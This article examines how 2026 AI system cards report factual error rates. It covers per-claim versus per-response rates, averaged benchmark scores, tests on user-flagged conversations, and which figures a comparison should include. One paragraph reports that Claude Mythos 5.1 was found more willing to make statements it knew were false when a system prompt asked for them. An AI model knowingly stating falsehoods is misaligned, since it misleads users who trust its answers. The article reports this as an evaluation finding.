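The developer could correctly announce a 30% lower error rate per claim, and a critic could correctly reply that each answer contains 40% more errors. The new model would make fewer errors per answer than the old one only if it kept its answers to 14 claims or fewer.

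The claim-level error rate is what someone needs when taking a single fact from an answer, but anyone forwarding the whole answer to a client needs to know how likely it is to contain at least one error.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.4 on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

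The 23% figure is ambiguous. If OpenAI means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, then at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. If it means that the error rate fell by 23%, and errors occur independently, then GPT-5.5 would have to make roughly 20% to 26% more claims per response to produce both results.

The word "fewer" can cause similar confusion. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that OpenAI claims a 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims compared with GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. If that means the number of false claims, a model could achieve most of the reduction by halving the length of its answers. Shorter answers alone would have a much smaller effect if it means the percentage of claims that are false.

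### Averages as headlines

The headline FACTS score is the average of four tests, so a strong result on one can hide a weak result on another. For example, o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus have almost the same average across the closed-book quiz and Grounding (46.7% and 46.4%), although o3 scores about 26 points higher on the quiz and about 26 points lower on Grounding. The average therefore doesn't show that Opus is the better choice for a reader who wants a faithful summary of a document.

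Although the average weights the tests equally, differences on the quiz tend to affect the ranking more, because the models' quiz scores span 61 points and their Grounding scores span 45. The average is also hard to interpret as a rate, because it combines the share of questions answered correctly with the share of long answers that contain no unsupported claims.

If one model leads on every test, it will also have the highest average however the tests are weighted, so readers can safely use the average. Otherwise, they need the separate scores, which Google DeepMind publishes for FACTS.

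### How releases in 2026 report factuality

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again uses conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. OpenAI checks whether Astra's response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. It reports "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings, but the text gives no figures. OpenAI cautions that it expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

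Testing models on flagged conversations can also favor a new model. Suppose two models are equally reliable overall but tend to fail on different prompts. If a developer reruns both models on prompts where the older one failed, the older model might fail on 60% and the newer one on 40%. The newer model would seem to make a third fewer errors without being any more reliable overall. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, expects such a test to give any new model a small edge. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test may also miss the most convincing ones.

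OpenAI handles answer length more carefully in its health tests than in its hallucination section, where the text gives no answer lengths or claim counts. For HealthBench Professional, which scores answers for clinicians against a checklist, OpenAI publishes average answer lengths and deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. The deduction lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model declined closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower. Anthropic could have presented the same change as higher accuracy or as more hallucination. If the model behaves the same way in long text, its answers will contain more true claims and more false ones, but this test can't confirm that it does.

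Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to make statements it knew were false when a system prompt called for them and it judged the harm to be low. An ordinary factual quiz wouldn't detect this because it tests what the model knows without prompting it to answer falsely.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes results for a quiz in 12 languages. The model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% right. Readers can calculate any of the common short-form error rates from these three shares.

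Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives short-form and long-form results for the same two models. Microsoft's reasoning model scored 31% on SimpleQA Verified, a short-answer quiz, and 98% on LongFact, where the score is factual precision (the share of claims in long answers that passed a check). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 29% and 98%. A model can therefore score low on a short-answer quiz even when nearly all the claims in its long answers pass the check.

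Both models' LongFact precision is rounded to 98%, so each could have an error rate anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, and one model's rate could be up to two-thirds higher than the other's. Microsoft used OpenAI's simplified claim-checking procedure but doesn't report the number of claims.

Microsoft also had people compare the two models' responses on 1,276 tasks, using a search engine to help check facts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference in factuality was −0.02, with a margin of 0.02, which Microsoft treats as roughly equal. The raters still slightly preferred MAI-Thinking-1 overall and rated it higher on conciseness and style, so a win in a general preference test is not evidence of fewer errors.

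LLM Stats' *LongFact* leaderboard lists MAI-Thinking-1 as the leader, with a score of 0.980. It lists no other models, though Sonnet 4.6 had the same score in Microsoft's own test.

The table below compares these reports with OpenAI's two from 2025. It omits Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which a search did not find, and the documents for Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7.

| Model | Test | Format | Search | Denominator | Claim counts in the text | Abstentions in the text |
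|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT conversations | Free text | On | Claims; responses | None, but a chart gives correct claims per response | None |
| GPT-5, October update | SimpleQA | Short | Not stated | All questions | Not applicable | About 4%, by subtraction |
| GPT-5.5 | Flagged conversations | Free text | Not stated | Claims; responses | "More" than GPT-5.4 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Flagged conversations | Free text | Not stated | Responses | None | None |
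| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed-book questions | Short | Off | Net score (right minus wrong) | Not applicable | Fewer than Mythos 5 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | SimpleQA Verified | Short | Not stated | All questions | Not applicable | None |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | LongFact | Long | Not stated | Extracted claims | None | None |

### What a comparative claim should report

To support a claim that one model makes fewer errors than another in long text, a developer should report at least the following for both models:

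- the exact version, the reasoning setting and whether the model could search
- the number of prompts, where they came from and how the developer chose them
- the average number of correct and incorrect claims per response, and how the score treats unclear ones
- the share of prompts the model declined, and how the score treats them
- who or what judged the claims, and how often people agreed with those judgments for each model
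- a margin of error

The counts of correct and incorrect claims are especially useful because they let readers calculate the error rate per claim, the number of errors per response and the amount of correct information. The share of declined prompts matters because a test can count a refusal as an error-free answer.

The GPT-5 conversation results include the claim counts, the search setting and a human check of the grader, but not the number of conversations. That omission matters more when the gap between models is small. With only 200 separate conversations per model, the gap in major errors between o3 and gpt-5-thinking (22.0% against 4.8%) would be more than five standard errors. The gap between o3 and GPT-4o (22.0% against 20.6%) would reach statistical significance only with about 6,600 conversations per model.

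### Why quizzes are still worth running

Marking a short answer takes far less work than checking every claim in a long one, so a developer can run a quiz on every new version of a model and use the long-form test when the quiz results change. The rise in wrong SimpleQA answers after the October 2025 update was a good reason to run a long-form test.

The correct answers on a short-answer test are mostly set before the test begins, so anyone can check a disputed grade or repeat the test on another model. When claim checkers grade long text, they can disagree about the same statement.

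Quizzes also measure recall directly, which can help explain a change in long answers. gpt-5-thinking recalled about as many SimpleQA facts as o3, so its much lower error rate in conversations probably came from something else, such as making more careful claims or using search better. Without the quiz result, greater knowledge would explain OpenAI's conversation results equally well.
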